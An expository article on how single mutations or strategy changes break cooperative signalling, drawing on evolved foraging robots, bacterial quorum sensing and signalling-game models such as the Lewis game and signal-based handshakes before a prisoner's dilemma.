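# How a small change in one agent can break cooperative signalling

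## The chain from signal to joint action, and what a mutation does to it

In cooperative signalling, one agent passes information to another, which acts on it to the benefit of one or both. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A honeybee returning to the hive dances to show its nestmates the direction and distance of food. Some bacteria release small molecules that a growing population uses to time the release of its digestive enzymes. Researchers have also evolved signalling from scratch in simulated robots and trained it into software agents, where they can change one part of one agent and observe the effect on the pair.

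The simplest case has two foragers and one patch of food that neither can see from a distance. One forager finds the food and switches on a light. The other sees the light, turns towards it and reaches the food. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, simulated nearly this situation with two wheeled robots in a walled arena one metre square. A robot detects the food, a circle of 10 cm radius, only by driving over it. Each robot can send a one-bit signal, and its partner senses the signal, its direction and its strength. Nothing in the design connects the signal to food, so any such connection has to evolve.

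An agent's controller is the rule or neural network that determines what the agent does, including whether it signals, based on what it senses. Montes-Gonzalez used a network with 1,768 parameters. Its inputs cover obstacles, the floor, the incoming signal and two internal states (the robot's "fear" and "hunger"), and its outputs set the wheel speeds and switch the signal on or off. A coordination chain is the sequence of signal, perception and action through which one agent's information changes another's behaviour. Each of these three steps is a link.

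Biologists define "signal" more narrowly than "anything informative". Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, adopts Thomas Scott-Phillips's definition, under which an act or structure is a signal if it affects the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the response evolved too. For agents that learn, training takes the place of evolution. A cue is information that an agent gives away without such a history. Smit's example is a predator's height, which other animals may take as a sign of danger although the predator did not grow tall to inform them. Robots also produce cues. When Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, made robots flash their lights at random, the light still showed where the food was, because robots that had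 found it stayed there. An agent is withholding if it has information a partner could use and does not signal, whether or not it has anything like intent.

### Muting the chain and making it mislead

A simple calculation shows how much the kind of change matters. Suppose the food is at one of two sites, and one forager knows which while the other has to choose. Each of the three links works with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and if any link fails the receiver picks a site at random. All three links work with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857, and the receiver then goes to the right site. In the other 0.143 of cases, it is right half the time. It therefore finds the food with probability 0.857 + 0.071, or about 0.93.

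| State of the chain | Calculation | Receiver finds the food |
|---|---|---|
| Every link works with probability 0.95 | 0.857 + 0.143 × 0.5 | 0.93 |
| One link weakened to 0.80 | 0.722 + 0.278 × 0.5 | 0.86 |
| One link silenced | 0 + 1 × 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Response reversed | 0 + 0.143 × 0.5 | 0.07 |
| Signal and response both reversed | 0.857 + 0.143 × 0.5 | 0.93 |

Weakening one of the three links does modest harm, but disabling any one of them removes the whole benefit of the chain, because the links' probabilities multiply and a single zero makes the product zero. Success stays at 0.50 if the signaller never switches on its light, if the receiver cannot see the light, or if the receiver sees it and does nothing. In each case, the receiver does only as well as it could have done alone.

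Reversing the response is worse than muting the chain. The receiver now goes to the wrong site whenever the chain works, and it finds the food only when a link fails and it guesses correctly. It would do better with no partner. If *q* is the probability that all three links work, the probability of success is (1 + *q*)/2 for the intact chain, 1/2 for the muted one and (1 − *q*)/2 for the reversed one. Reversal therefore lowers the probability of success by *q*, twice as much as muting does, and this loss grows as the chain becomes more reliable.

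A reversed chain still carries all its information, so a second reversal, this time in the signaller, restores success to 0.93. If the signaller goes silent, no change in the receiver can restore success.

The gap between muting and misleading is widest when there are few places to look. With ten sites, the probability of success is 0.87 when the chain is intact and 0.10 when the signal is muted and the receiver has to guess. If the receiver instead avoids the signalled site and searches one of the other nine, the probability is 0.014, only a little lower than with muting. Muting would do no harm if the receiver could see the food for itself, and Montes-Gonzalez found that signalling disappeared when the robots had a compass pointing to the food.

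### How one number can break a link

In the evolutionary studies, the small change is a mutation, a random heritable change to a controller's parameters or to the genes that encode them. Studies of learning agents change the agents by other means, such as further training or an altered message. Montes-Gonzalez mutates the genes by adding small random noise. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, flip single bits in a 240-bit string. Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014), in *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, replace a whole parameter with a new random value.

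In the controller used by Floreano and colleagues, ten inputs connect directly to three outputs through 30 weights, each between −1 and 1. Each output is the weighted sum of the inputs, squeezed into the same range without changing its sign. One output controls a blue light, which is on when the value is greater than zero. Suppose a robot is standing on food, so its food input is 1, and its other inputs together contribute −0.20 to the light output. If the weight on the food input is 0.25, the sum is +0.05 and the light is on. Lowering the weight to 0.15 makes the sum −0.05 and turns the light off. This change is only a twentieth of the weight's range, but it takes the robot from always signalling in that situation to never signalling. Raising the weight from 0.25 to 0.90, a change more than six times as large, would leave the light on.

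The other two outputs drive the robot's tracks, forwards if positive and backwards if negative, so here a change of sign can alter where a robot goes when it sees a light. Blythe and Scott-Phillips make the same point with four numbers per agent. Brightness, *b*, sets how readily an agent uses its light, and contrast, *c*, sets whether the light marks the presence of food (positive) or its absence (negative). Mobility, *m*, sets how readily the agent moves, and directionality, *d*, sets whether it moves towards lights (positive) or away from them (negative). The products *bc* and *md* measure the signal and the response, and communication exists when both are close to 1. One mutation can take *b* from 1 to 0, so that the agent stops signalling. Another can take *c* from 1 to nearly −1, so that the agent lights up where there is no food, or change *d* in the same way, so that it moves away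 from lights that mark food.

Many mutations leave the chain from signal to joint action intact. In the experiment of Floreano and colleagues, each new genome had 2.4 bits flipped on average, and only about 9 per cent of genomes had none flipped. If the eight bits that encode each weight form an ordinary binary number, one flip changes the weight by between 0.008 and about 1. Well-established signalling systems persisted despite these mutations.

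Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, counted how many mutations changed behaviour, though in robots that shared food and did not signal. They took 4,000 evolved robots from each of two treatments and flipped one bit in one randomly chosen gene of each robot, which shifted that gene by an eighth of its range. They then compared each robot's behaviour before and after the mutation across 100 trials. In one treatment, 2,664 robots changed significantly in how much food they collected, how much they shared, or both, so about a third of the mutations had no measurable effect. In the other, 808 robots changed, so about four fifths of the mutations had no measurable effect. The proportions would differ for signalling, and with a 5 per cent significance threshold some of the counted effects must be due to chance.

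The same experiment shows why it can be hard to predict which mutations matter. In nearly 60 per cent of the robots, the effect of one mutation depended on whether the robot already carried another. The controller also had a hidden layer whose neurons fed both the wheels and the decision to share, so a single flip could disturb both movement and sharing. In the simpler network of Floreano and colleagues, each weight feeds one output, so a flip in one weight can directly alter the light or a track, but not both. When a mutated pair with a more complicated network fails, researchers have to check that the mutation broke the signalling and did not just make the robots worse at driving.

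### Who pays for a signal

Whether a mutation lasts depends on fitness, the score that determines which controllers are copied into the next generation, either in an experiment or in nature. Two agents have a common interest in signalling when both gain fitness from a working chain, but their interests conflict when the signaller gains more fitness by leaving the other uninformed.

Producing light did not in itself lower a robot's fitness in the experiments by Floreano and colleagues, but signalling food could. At most eight of the ten robots in a colony could feed at once, and robots at the food sometimes pushed each other away, so a robot that attracted others risked losing its place. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* distinguishes cooperation, which raises the fitness of both parties, from altruism, which lowers the fitness of the one that helps.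 By these definitions, emitting light at a food patch is cooperation when there is room for everyone, but it can be altruism when the patch is crowded.

According to Hamilton's rule, altruistic behaviour becomes more common when *rb* − *c* > 0, where *c* is the fitness cost to the helper, *b* the benefit to the recipient and *r* their relatedness. For a signaller, *c* is the feeding it loses because others come, and *b* is the feeding those others gain. If a signaller loses one unit and its partner gains three, signalling should spread when *r* is greater than one third. Waibel and colleagues tested the rule on food sharing, using 20 populations for each of 25 combinations of relatedness and cost-to-benefit ratio, and sharing evolved wherever *r* exceeded *c*/*b*.

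Relatedness measures how much more likely group members are to share genes than random members of the population. It is 0 for groups assembled at random and 1 for clones. Waibel and colleagues produced intermediate values by mixing clones. In a group of six clones and two robots unrelated to them or to each other, a robot and a randomly chosen groupmate are copies of each other with probability 30/56, so relatedness is about 0.54. The level of selection also matters. In some treatments, Floreano and colleagues bred from the best fifth of all individual robots, and in others from every robot in the best fifth of colonies. Under colony selection, a robot gains nothing by outscoring its colony-mates, because either all of them enter the breeding pool or none do.

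The two robots of Montes-Gonzalez form a clonal team, meaning that they carry the same controller, so a mutation changes both. Their fitness is the average over the two. If the mutation silences the signal, success in the two-site example drops to 0.50 whichever robot finds the food. If a silent mutant is instead paired with an unmutated forager, the mutant still receives a signal when its partner finds the food, and succeeds with probability 0.93, as before. When the mutant finds the food, it sends no signal, and only its partner's success falls. A mutant with a reversed response to the signal bears the loss itself, because it goes to the wrong site.

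### A failed pair, a spreading mutant, a collapsed system

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether a pair or group that carries the change fails at its task, whether the mutant becomes more common, and whether signalling disappears from the population. The calculation with two sites answers only the first, and only for a pair.

In bacteria, the effect of losing the response to a signal can depend on a cell's neighbours. Popat, Pollitt and colleagues (2015), in *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown*, studied a species whose cells must respond to one another's signal molecules to digest the protein they grow on. A group descended from a single cell that has lost this response grows poorly. But Popat and colleagues report that in earlier experiments such mutants increased in frequency when relatedness was low, because they could live off the enzymes of neighbours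 that still responded. They did not increase when relatedness was high.

A mutant that spreads does not necessarily destroy the signalling system. In Mitri and colleagues' experiments with competing robots, selection reduced the light emitted near food but never eliminated it. As the light became less informative, other robots followed it less, so a robot gained less by hiding the food. A population can also keep its signals while mutation continues to produce broken signallers, if selection removes those signallers as fast as they appear.

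A population can keep its signalling system because groups that change it do worse. In experiments by Floreano and colleagues, some colonies signalled food and approached the light, while others signalled poison and avoided it. The food-signalling colonies did better, yet where either system was well established, no population switched to the other over the last 200 generations. The researchers argue that changing only the signal or only the response would destroy the system and lower performance, so the intermediate step never became established. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* (Cambier, Miletitch and colleagues, 2020) describes the same obstacle at the origin of signalling, where a signal without a response, or a response without a signal, is useless or harmful and easily lost. Smit likewise thinks it unlikely that signals arise directly, since sender and receiver would need different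 but complementary mutations at the same time.

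## What signalling games predict when strategies mutate

Signalling games reduce the chain from signal to joint action to a few rules, so we can calculate which agents each mutation harms and by how much. The philosopher David Lewis introduced the standard game in his 1969 book *Convention* to explain how signals can have a meaning that nobody agreed on in advance. Economists, linguists and biologists later applied the game to populations where successful strategies multiply, as Pawlowitsch (2006) recounts in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language*.

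### Payoffs in the Lewis game

In the smallest version, the world is in one of two equally likely states. The sender sees the state and sends signal A or signal B. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses between two acts, each suited to a different state. Both agents earn 1 if the act suits the state and 0 otherwise. Sending a signal does not reduce what the sender earns.

An agent's strategy, which replaces the controller here, has four entries: the signal for state 1, the signal for state 2, the act after A and the act after B. Suppose the residents of a population all send A in state 1 and B in state 2, and take act 1 after A and act 2 after B. They always succeed. The opposite code, with A and B swapped, would work just as well.

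Agents meet in random pairs and spend half their time in each role, so an agent's payoff is the average of its success as a sender and as a receiver. If a single mutant among the residents always sends A, its partners always respond with act 1, which is right half the time, so the mutant earns 0.5 as a sender. It still responds correctly to the residents' signals and earns 1 as a receiver, for an average of 0.75. If a mutant instead swaps its signals, sending B in state 1 and A in state 2, its partners choose the wrong act every time. It still earns 1 as a receiver, so it averages 0.5. A mutant that swaps both its signals and its responses fails in both roles and earns 0.

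The last column of the table gives the payoff in a clonal team, where mutants deal only with each other.

| Change in strategy | As sender to residents | As receiver from residents | Lone mutant's average | Clonal team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always sends the same signal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Always takes the same act | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Swaps its signals | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
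| Swaps its responses | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Swaps both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If signal B is an unlit lamp, an agent whose lamp never lights always sends B, and a lone mutant of this kind loses a quarter of its payoff. In the earlier example of two foragers, a silent mutant lost nothing, because only its partner went hungry. In the Lewis game, the sender benefits when the receiver succeeds, so selection acts against silence even when the mutant is surrounded by unrelated agents. Any conclusion from the game that selection protects signalling depends on the assumption that senders share in the receiver's success.

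Relatedness lowers the payoff of most of these mutations. If a silent mutant meets its own kind with probability *r* and residents otherwise, it earns 0.75 − 0.25*r*. A mutant with swapped signals earns 0.5 − 0.5*r*, which falls to zero in a clonal team. The double swap is the exception, because its carriers understand each other perfectly.

### The valley between two codes

A double swap is a complete, working code that differs from the one the residents use. If a fraction *x* of a randomly mixing population carries it, each carrier earns *x* and each resident earns 1 − *x*. Selection therefore removes a double swap while it is rare, and it can spread only once it makes up more than half the population.

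In a clonal team, swapping both the signals and the responses leaves the payoff at 1, but swapping only one of them reduces it to 0. Biologists call a series of poor intermediates between two good solutions a fitness valley. A team could cross the valley in one step if both swaps occurred in the same offspring. If each swap has a probability of 0.001 and they are independent, this happens on average once in a million births.

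The valley is shallower when mutations change one entry at a time. Suppose the team changes its signal for state 1, then its response to B, then its signal for state 2, and finally its response to A.

| Entries changed | Clonal team | Lone mutant among residents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

The team loses half its payoff with the first change and nothing more with the next two, so it can drift until the fourth change restores success. The lone mutant cannot recover this way, because it loses another quarter of the payoff with each further change.

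Switching codes brings no gain when the two are equally good. If the other code had a payoff of 2 instead of 1, a rare double mutant that met its own kind with probability *r* would average 2*r*, against the residents' 1. It would therefore spread only if *r* were greater than one half. Mutants with only one of the two changes would still do poorly, which fits the robot colonies that kept signalling poison although signalling food worked better.

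### Selection and mutation together

Payoffs against a uniform population show which rare mutants selection removes, but they do not show where a mixed population ends up when mutation never stops. For that, theorists use the replicator-mutator equation. Hofbauer and Huttegger (2008), in *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games*, treat senders and receivers as two separate populations, an arrangement that can also represent separate genes for sending and receiving. For senders, the equation is:

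*dxᵢ/dt* = *xᵢ*(*fᵢ* − *f*) + *ε*(1 − *m* *xᵢ*)

Here *xᵢ* is the share of senders that use strategy *i*, *fᵢ* is its payoff against the current receivers, and *f* is the average payoff of all senders. The term *xᵢ*(*fᵢ* − *f*) is selection, which increases a strategy's share if its payoff is above average and decreases it if its payoff is below. The term *ε*(1 − *m* *xᵢ*) is mutation, where *ε* is the mutation rate and *m* is the number of strategies, four in the two-state game. Each strategy gains *ε* from mutation and loses in proportion to its share, so mutation increases the share of any strategy rarer than 1/*m* and decreases the share of any more common one. Skyrms (2010), in *Signals*, describes the same idea in terms of offspring, most of which keep their parent's strategy while a small fraction mutate to all types with equal probability. Receivers follow a matching equation with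 their own mutation rate, *δ*.

The equation gives the share of broken signallers in a working population. Near a perfect code, a sender strategy that earns *s* less than the average settles at a share of about *ε*/*s*, where selection removes it as fast as mutation adds it. With *ε* = 0.001, each of the two constant senders makes up 0.2 per cent of the population and the swapped sender 0.1 per cent. If receivers mutate at the same rate, signalling still succeeds about 99.4 per cent of the time.

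Hofbauer and Huttegger proved that when there are two equally likely states, the population moves from almost any starting mixture of strategies to one of the two perfect codes, apart from a few mutants that keep appearing.

The result changes when one state is more common, or matters more, than the other. Let *p* be the weight of that state, more than one half. A receiver that ignores all signals and always takes the act for that state earns *p*. If nearly all receivers do this, senders gain nothing by being informative, and receivers do best to ignore uninformative senders. Without mutation, a sizeable set of starting populations evolves towards this combination of uninformative senders and receivers who ignore them.

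Whether mutation frees the population depends on which side mutates more. A few mutant receivers still respond to signals, and they give a small advantage to senders whose code they share. Those senders in turn favour more such receivers. Sender mutation works against this by pushing the senders back towards an even mixture of codes, in which signals carry no information. Hofbauer and Huttegger found that the indifferent state is stable when

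*δ*/*ε* < 2(2*p* − 1)² / (1 − 2*p* + 2*p*²).

At *p* = 0.6, the population can remain stuck only if receivers mutate less than about 0.15 times as often as senders. At *p* = 0.9, the threshold is about 1.56, so the population can remain stuck even if receivers mutate one and a half times as often as senders. When the two rates are equal, the population can remain stuck if *p* is above 0.79. Hofbauer and Huttegger proved that the indifferent state is unstable when the ratio of receiver to sender mutation is above the threshold. The claim that almost every population then reaches a perfect code has been proved only for a reduced game, and for the full game it is based on simulations.

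When *p* is high, the population loses less by staying stuck. At *p* = 0.9, it succeeds nine times in ten without any signals.

### Why silence tends to persist

Signalling is unusually easy to start in the Lewis game, even when the states are equally likely. Suppose everyone always sends A and takes act 1, earning 0.5. A mutant that sends B in state 2 still earns 0.5, because its partners ignore the signal. A mutant that would respond correctly to B also earns 0.5, because no one sends it B. Either mutation can therefore persist by chance. An agent with both mutations earns 0.5 with the original agents and 1 with its own kind, so it has an advantage as soon as it meets another like itself.

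A small loss per encounter removes this easy start. Suppose the agent with both changes loses *k* per encounter on average, because signals use energy or because responding to them wastes time. If a fraction *x* of the population shares its strategy, it gains 0.5*x* over a resident and loses *k*, so it spreads only if *x* is greater than 2*k*. If *k* is 0.02, selection favours signalling when more than 4 per cent of the population uses it and removes it when fewer do.

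Scott-Phillips and colleagues argue that a population without signalling tends to stay without it, because signals and responses depend on each other. They suggest that signalling could start from behaviour that already exists for other reasons. If animals or robots give away information through a cue, receivers can evolve a response to it, and selection can then act on the senders.

The argument concerns how hard it is for signalling to start, and does not rule it out. Cambier and colleagues note that signalling has evolved in several experiments where the fitness score did not reward communication itself.

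### Imperfect codes, and how drift removes them

With three or more states, a population can also settle on a code that only partly works. Pawlowitsch describes a simulation by Martin Nowak and David Krakauer, published in 1999, in which agents began with random rules for sending and receiving and left offspring in proportion to their success at communicating. The population converged on a common code, but some signals went unused while several events shared a single signal.

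Such a code can be hard to improve. *Finite populations choose an optimal language* (Pawlowitsch, 2007) gives an example in which senders use signal 1 or signal 2 for state 1, and signal 3 for both state 2 and state 3. Receivers take signals 1 and 2 to mean state 1, and on signal 3 they guess between states 2 and 3. If the three states are equally likely, the population succeeds two thirds of the time. A single mutant with a perfect code, which assigns each signal to the state with the same number, succeeds only half the time with the residents if they choose at random. For example, when the mutant sends signal 2 for state 2, the residents take it to mean state 1.

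Pawlowitsch (2008), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system*, worked out which codes have this kind of protection. She calls them neutrally stable, meaning that no rare mutant can do better, although some can do equally well. A neutrally stable code can use one signal for two events, or two signals for one event. But a code loses its protection if two events share the same two signals, or if one signal is never used while some event is never understood.

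Changes that don't affect success can make escape possible by leaving a signal unused. In the example, senders lose nothing by drifting from a mixture of signals 1 and 2 to signal 1 alone, and receivers lose nothing by drifting towards always reading signal 3 as state 2. Signal 2 is then unused, and receivers never recognise state 3. A mutant sender that uses signal 2 for state 3 therefore loses nothing, and it gains once some receiver happens to respond correctly, which improves the code.

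In a finite population, chance can even carry a mutant through a period of lower fitness. Pawlowitsch models this with a process in which one individual at a time reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces an individual chosen at random. A mutation without any effect takes over a population of *N* with probability 1/*N*, which serves as the benchmark. If payoffs make only a small difference to fitness, a mutant beats the benchmark when

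*a* + *b* > 2*d*,

where *a* is what two mutants earn together, *b* what a mutant earns with a resident, and *d* what two residents earn together. The perfect mutant in the three-state example has *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.67, so selection favours its eventual takeover even though it does worse than the residents when it first appears.

No mutant can pass this test against a perfect code, because neither *a* nor *b* can be greater than *d*. In the two-state game, *a* + *b* is 1.25 for a silent mutant, 0.5 for one with swapped signals and 1 for the double swap, all below the required 2. The disadvantage of the double swap grows quickly with population size. If payoffs account for a tenth of fitness, Pawlowitsch's formula gives the double swap an 8.7 per cent chance of taking over a population of 10, compared with 10 per cent for a neutral mutation. In a population of 100, its chance is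 about 0.14 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a neutral mutation.

Hofbauer and Huttegger (2015), in *Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games*, reached a similar conclusion for very large populations with steady mutation. They studied three equally likely states and three signals, where six codes are perfect and the best imperfect ones succeed two thirds of the time. When the mutation rates of senders and receivers are within a factor of two, all the resting points they found near imperfect codes are unstable, so a population near one moves away from it. They could not prove they had found every resting point, but a numerical search found no others. They also expect the result to fail when the states are unequally likely, because receivers can again do well by ignoring signals.

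In these results, mutation breaks the signalling of individual agents but also keeps a population from getting stuck with a poor code. As long as sender and receiver want the same outcome, selection can remove the agents whose signalling is broken while the population moves towards better communication.

Unlike mutation, misperception disrupts signalling without changing any agent's strategy. Nowak and Krakauer showed that it sets an "error limit" on how many things a code of simple signals can usefully describe. Suppose a receiver is a quarter as likely to perceive any given wrong signal as the right one. With *n* signals, it then perceives the right one with probability 1/(1 + 0.25(*n* − 1)). The expected number of states it can identify is *n* times this, or 1.6 with two signals and 3.1 with ten. Adding signals can never raise this number above 4, because each one makes the others harder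 to tell apart. They argue that combining a few easily distinguished sounds into words overcomes the limit.

### Signals before a prisoner's dilemma

The analysis so far assumes that sender and receiver succeed or fail together. In a prisoner's dilemma, one can gain at the other's expense. Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. Two cooperators get 2 each, and two defectors get 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Whatever its partner does, an agent gets 1 more by defecting.

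Suppose agents can send a signal before they choose, and sending it doesn't affect their payoffs. In a population of defectors that never signal, a mutant appears that sends the signal, cooperates with anyone else who sends it and defects against everyone else. Residents cannot exploit the mutant, because it defects against them. When two mutants meet, each earns 2. In 1990 Arthur Robson described this as a "secret handshake", in which the signal lets cooperators recognise each other in a population that doesn't otherwise use it.

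The handshake sustains cooperation only while every agent that sends the signal also cooperates. A mutant that sends the signal and then defects earns a payoff of 3 from every cooperator it meets.

| Agent's strategy | Against a handshake cooperator | Against a signalling defector | Against a silent defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake cooperator | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Signalling defector | 3 | 0 | 0 |
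| Silent defector | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Signalling defectors always earn more than handshake cooperators, so they spread. Once they outnumber the cooperators by more than two to one, the cooperators do worse than agents that never signal. Cooperation collapses, and everyone sends a signal that no longer brings any benefit.

Silence can then become the new handshake. Suppose an agent stays silent, cooperates with silent partners and defects against signallers. Signalling defectors can't exploit it, and it earns 2 when it meets its own kind. It does well until silent defectors exploit it, which returns the population to its starting state.

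Building cooperative signalling takes more changes to a strategy than breaking it. A strategy here has three entries: whether to signal, how to treat signallers and how to treat silent partners. Turning a silent defector into a handshake cooperator takes two changes, in the signal and in the response to it. Turning a handshake cooperator into a signalling defector takes one, from cooperating with signallers to defecting against them. The mutant still sends the signal and its partner still perceives it, but the mutant profits from the changed action, whereas in the Lewis game every such mutant loses.

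Relatedness can stop signalling defectors from spreading. If a defector meets its own kind with probability *r* and handshake cooperators otherwise, it earns 3(1 − *r*) on average, while the cooperators earn 2. It spreads only when *r* is less than one third, the ratio of cost to benefit in Hamilton's rule. In a clonal team, the mutation turns every member into a defector at once, so the team's payoff falls from 2 to 0.

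### Models that keep cooperation going

Two models from 2026 test whether cooperation can survive these cycles. In Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, random change comes from exploration, in which an agent occasionally drops its strategy and picks one of the eight possible strategies at random. Otherwise it may copy a neighbour, and is more likely to do so if the neighbour earns more. Because exploration can change an agent's signal and both its responses at once, a silent defector can become a handshake cooperator in one step.

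The simulations had 2,500 agents, and in the main cases each interacted with about four neighbours on a grid or network. Sending a signal did not reduce an agent's payoff, but six of the eight strategies carried a "reasoning cost". The two exceptions were always signalling and always cooperating, and never signalling and always defecting. Averaged over many settings, cooperation was highest when agents explored in about one update in a thousand. At that rate, exploration produces a new handshake cooperator roughly once every three rounds.

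The population went through a cycle slightly different from Robson's. Handshake cooperators displaced silent defectors. Once defectors were rare, agents that cooperated with everyone did just as well and avoided the penalty for reasoning, so they replaced the handshake cooperators. These unconditional cooperators were vulnerable to a silent exploiter, which defects against signallers but cooperates with silent partners. Silent defectors then exploited this type. The eight strategies included a mutant that signals and then defects, but the cycle Song and colleagues report does not depend on it.

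The speed of the cycle depends on the exploration rate. In runs that began with only silent defectors, the population stayed that way at a rate of one in 100,000. At one in 10,000, large waves of cooperation rose and collapsed, with long periods of defection between them. At one in 100 or more, new strategies broke up groups of cooperators before they could grow. At one in 1,000, new strategies appeared often enough to end the periods of defection but rarely enough to leave the groups of cooperators intact.

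The benefit of exploration depends heavily on who meets whom. When everyone could meet everyone, cooperation failed completely without exploration and rose only trivially with it. On networks with a few highly connected agents, cooperation was nearly complete without exploration, and exploration reduced it. The dilemmas that Song and colleagues tested were also mild, with the benefit of cooperation always more than four times its cost, compared with three times in the example above. When they made the dilemma severe enough or the reasoning cost high enough, the advantage of moderate exploration disappeared.

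*The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) models agents that choose among 100 signals, each with a fixed cost between 0 and 0.5. Each agent inherits a probability of sending each signal and a rule for whether to cooperate or defect on seeing it. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one agent defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Even the most expensive signal therefore costs only a quarter of what each agent gains when both switch from defecting to cooperating.

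In this model, mutation changes sending in smaller steps than responding. With probability 0.001, an offspring becomes more inclined to send one randomly chosen signal. If its parent never sent that signal, the offspring sends it about one time in six. Also with probability 0.001, mutation resets ten of the 100 entries in the offspring's list of responses at random, which changes about five of them.

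Among 1,800 agents that met at random, cooperation persisted for 100,000 generations, but defection remained more common. In most encounters one agent cooperated and the other defected, and mutual cooperation was comparatively rare. On a grid of 1,600 agents, cooperation rose substantially.

Signals spread according to the cooperation they attracted minus their cost, so even expensive ones could survive if they attracted enough. The cost itself did not sustain cooperation. A new signal did well while few defectors used it, then lost its value as more adopted it, by which time another signal could take its place. To test this explanation, Abolhasani and colleagues wrote a simplified version that tracked only average frequencies and ignored any link between the signals agents sent and the responses they gave. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma collapsed in this version, but returned when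 they added a bonus for rare signals. They chose the size of the bonus to suit each game, so the test shows that protecting rare signals would be enough to sustain cooperation, but not how much protection the full simulation provides.

In populations that mix at random, Song and colleagues found almost no cooperation, while Abolhasani and colleagues found a moderate amount. The number of available signals is one likely reason. With 100 signals, cooperators can keep moving to one that defectors have not yet adopted, while an agent that can only signal or stay silent soon runs out of alternatives. But the models also differ in their payoffs, their costs and the way strategies spread, and neither group isolated the number of signals as the cause. In both models, mutants can exploit any single handshake, and cooperation lasts because new handshakes keep replacing broken ones.

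### Bodies and graded behaviour

The games treat a mutation as a jump from one complete rule to another. Many real changes are smaller: a lamp that lights slightly less often at food, or a turn towards the light that is slightly too wide. The two-state game can accommodate some of this. If a sender uses the right signal with probability *s* and a receiver takes the right act with probability *t*, they succeed with probability

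½ + 2(*s* − ½)(*t* − ½).

Cutting *s* from 1 to 0.9 with a perfect receiver lowers the payoff by only a tenth. If receivers already respond a little, with *t* at 0.6, a slightly more informative sender immediately earns more. A clonal team could also switch gradually from one code to the other without its payoff ever falling below 0.5, whereas suddenly swapping its signals would take the payoff to 0. The depth of the valley therefore depends on how large a step mutation can take. The modeller chooses that size in a game, but in a real controller it depends on the wiring.

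The equations also make every wrong strategy equally likely to arise. Mutations to robot controllers don't work that way. When Waibel and colleagues mutated their food-sharing robots, many of the mutations had no measurable effect. The games also leave out mutations that affect other behaviour, such as one that makes a robot drive into a wall while still signalling correctly.

Robots also reveal information through their position and movement. In the Lewis game, a partner learns nothing from an agent that always sends the same signal, but a silent robot that stops at the food is still visible there. Its partner may therefore do better than the game predicts, and selection for concealment has to act on movement as well as on the signal. A payoff table also fixes whether sender and receiver share an interest, whereas at a real food patch that can change with crowding.

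## Robot colonies evolved to tell each other where food is

Floreano and colleagues used robots to test how signalling evolves when sender and receiver share an interest and when they do not. They put ten robots in an arena with one patch of food and one of poison, and gave each robot a blue light. They varied how closely the robots were related and whether individuals or whole colonies competed to breed. Fitness depended only on feeding, and the light had no preset meaning.

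### The arena and the robots

The arena was three metres square, with the food a metre from one corner and the poison a metre from the opposite corner. Both glowed red, and a robot could see the glow from anywhere, but it could not tell them apart until it drove onto the paper underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison. A trial lasted one minute, divided into 1,200 steps of 50 milliseconds. A robot gained a point for each step it spent on the food and lost a point for each step on the poison. Every colony went through ten trials from random starting positions.

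Without other information, a robot has to try one of the two red objects, and it loses time and points if it chooses the poison. A blue light at the poison is in principle as informative as one at the food, because identifying either object also identifies the other.

One of the controller's ten inputs registers food and another registers poison. Each jumps to 1 on contact and fades by 5 per cent per step after the robot leaves, so it halves in about 0.7 seconds. The other eight inputs come from an all-round camera and measure the amounts of red and blue in each quarter of the scene. Thirty evolved weights connect these inputs to the two tracks and the light.

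The network is simple enough to match each link of the coordination chain to particular weights. Whether a robot signals depends on the ten weights that feed its light, especially those from the food and poison inputs. Its response to blue light depends on the eight weights that run from the four blue inputs to the two tracks. A robot turns towards blue light on its left if that light drives the right track harder than the left, and turns away if it drives the left track harder. The camera does not evolve, so mutations cannot stop it from detecting blue light, but they can shrink these eight weights until the light has no effect on the robot's movement.

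Floreano and colleagues evolved the robots' genomes in a simulator that modelled the robots' physics. They then loaded evolved genomes into real robots and reported that they behaved as they had in simulation. The evidence is a film, with no scores for the physical robots, so it does not show how reliably the behaviour transfers. *Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of simulated and physical robots in which self-organised communication did not always transfer with the same efficiency.

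### Four ways of breeding

Each population had 100 colonies and evolved for 500 generations from random genomes. The four treatments combined clonal or unrelated colonies with selection on individuals or on colonies, and each treatment had 20 populations. In every generation, 200 of the 1,000 robots became parents. For clonal colonies, the parents produced 100 new genomes, and the experimenters copied each one ten times. For unrelated colonies, the parents produced 1,000 genomes, which were distributed at random among the colonies. Another 20 populations per treatment evolved with their lights disabled, to show how well robots could forage without signals.

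Clones are also common in engineering. Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues (2025) explain in *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* that using a swarm of clones turns collective decision-making into a problem of optimising a single set of parameters.

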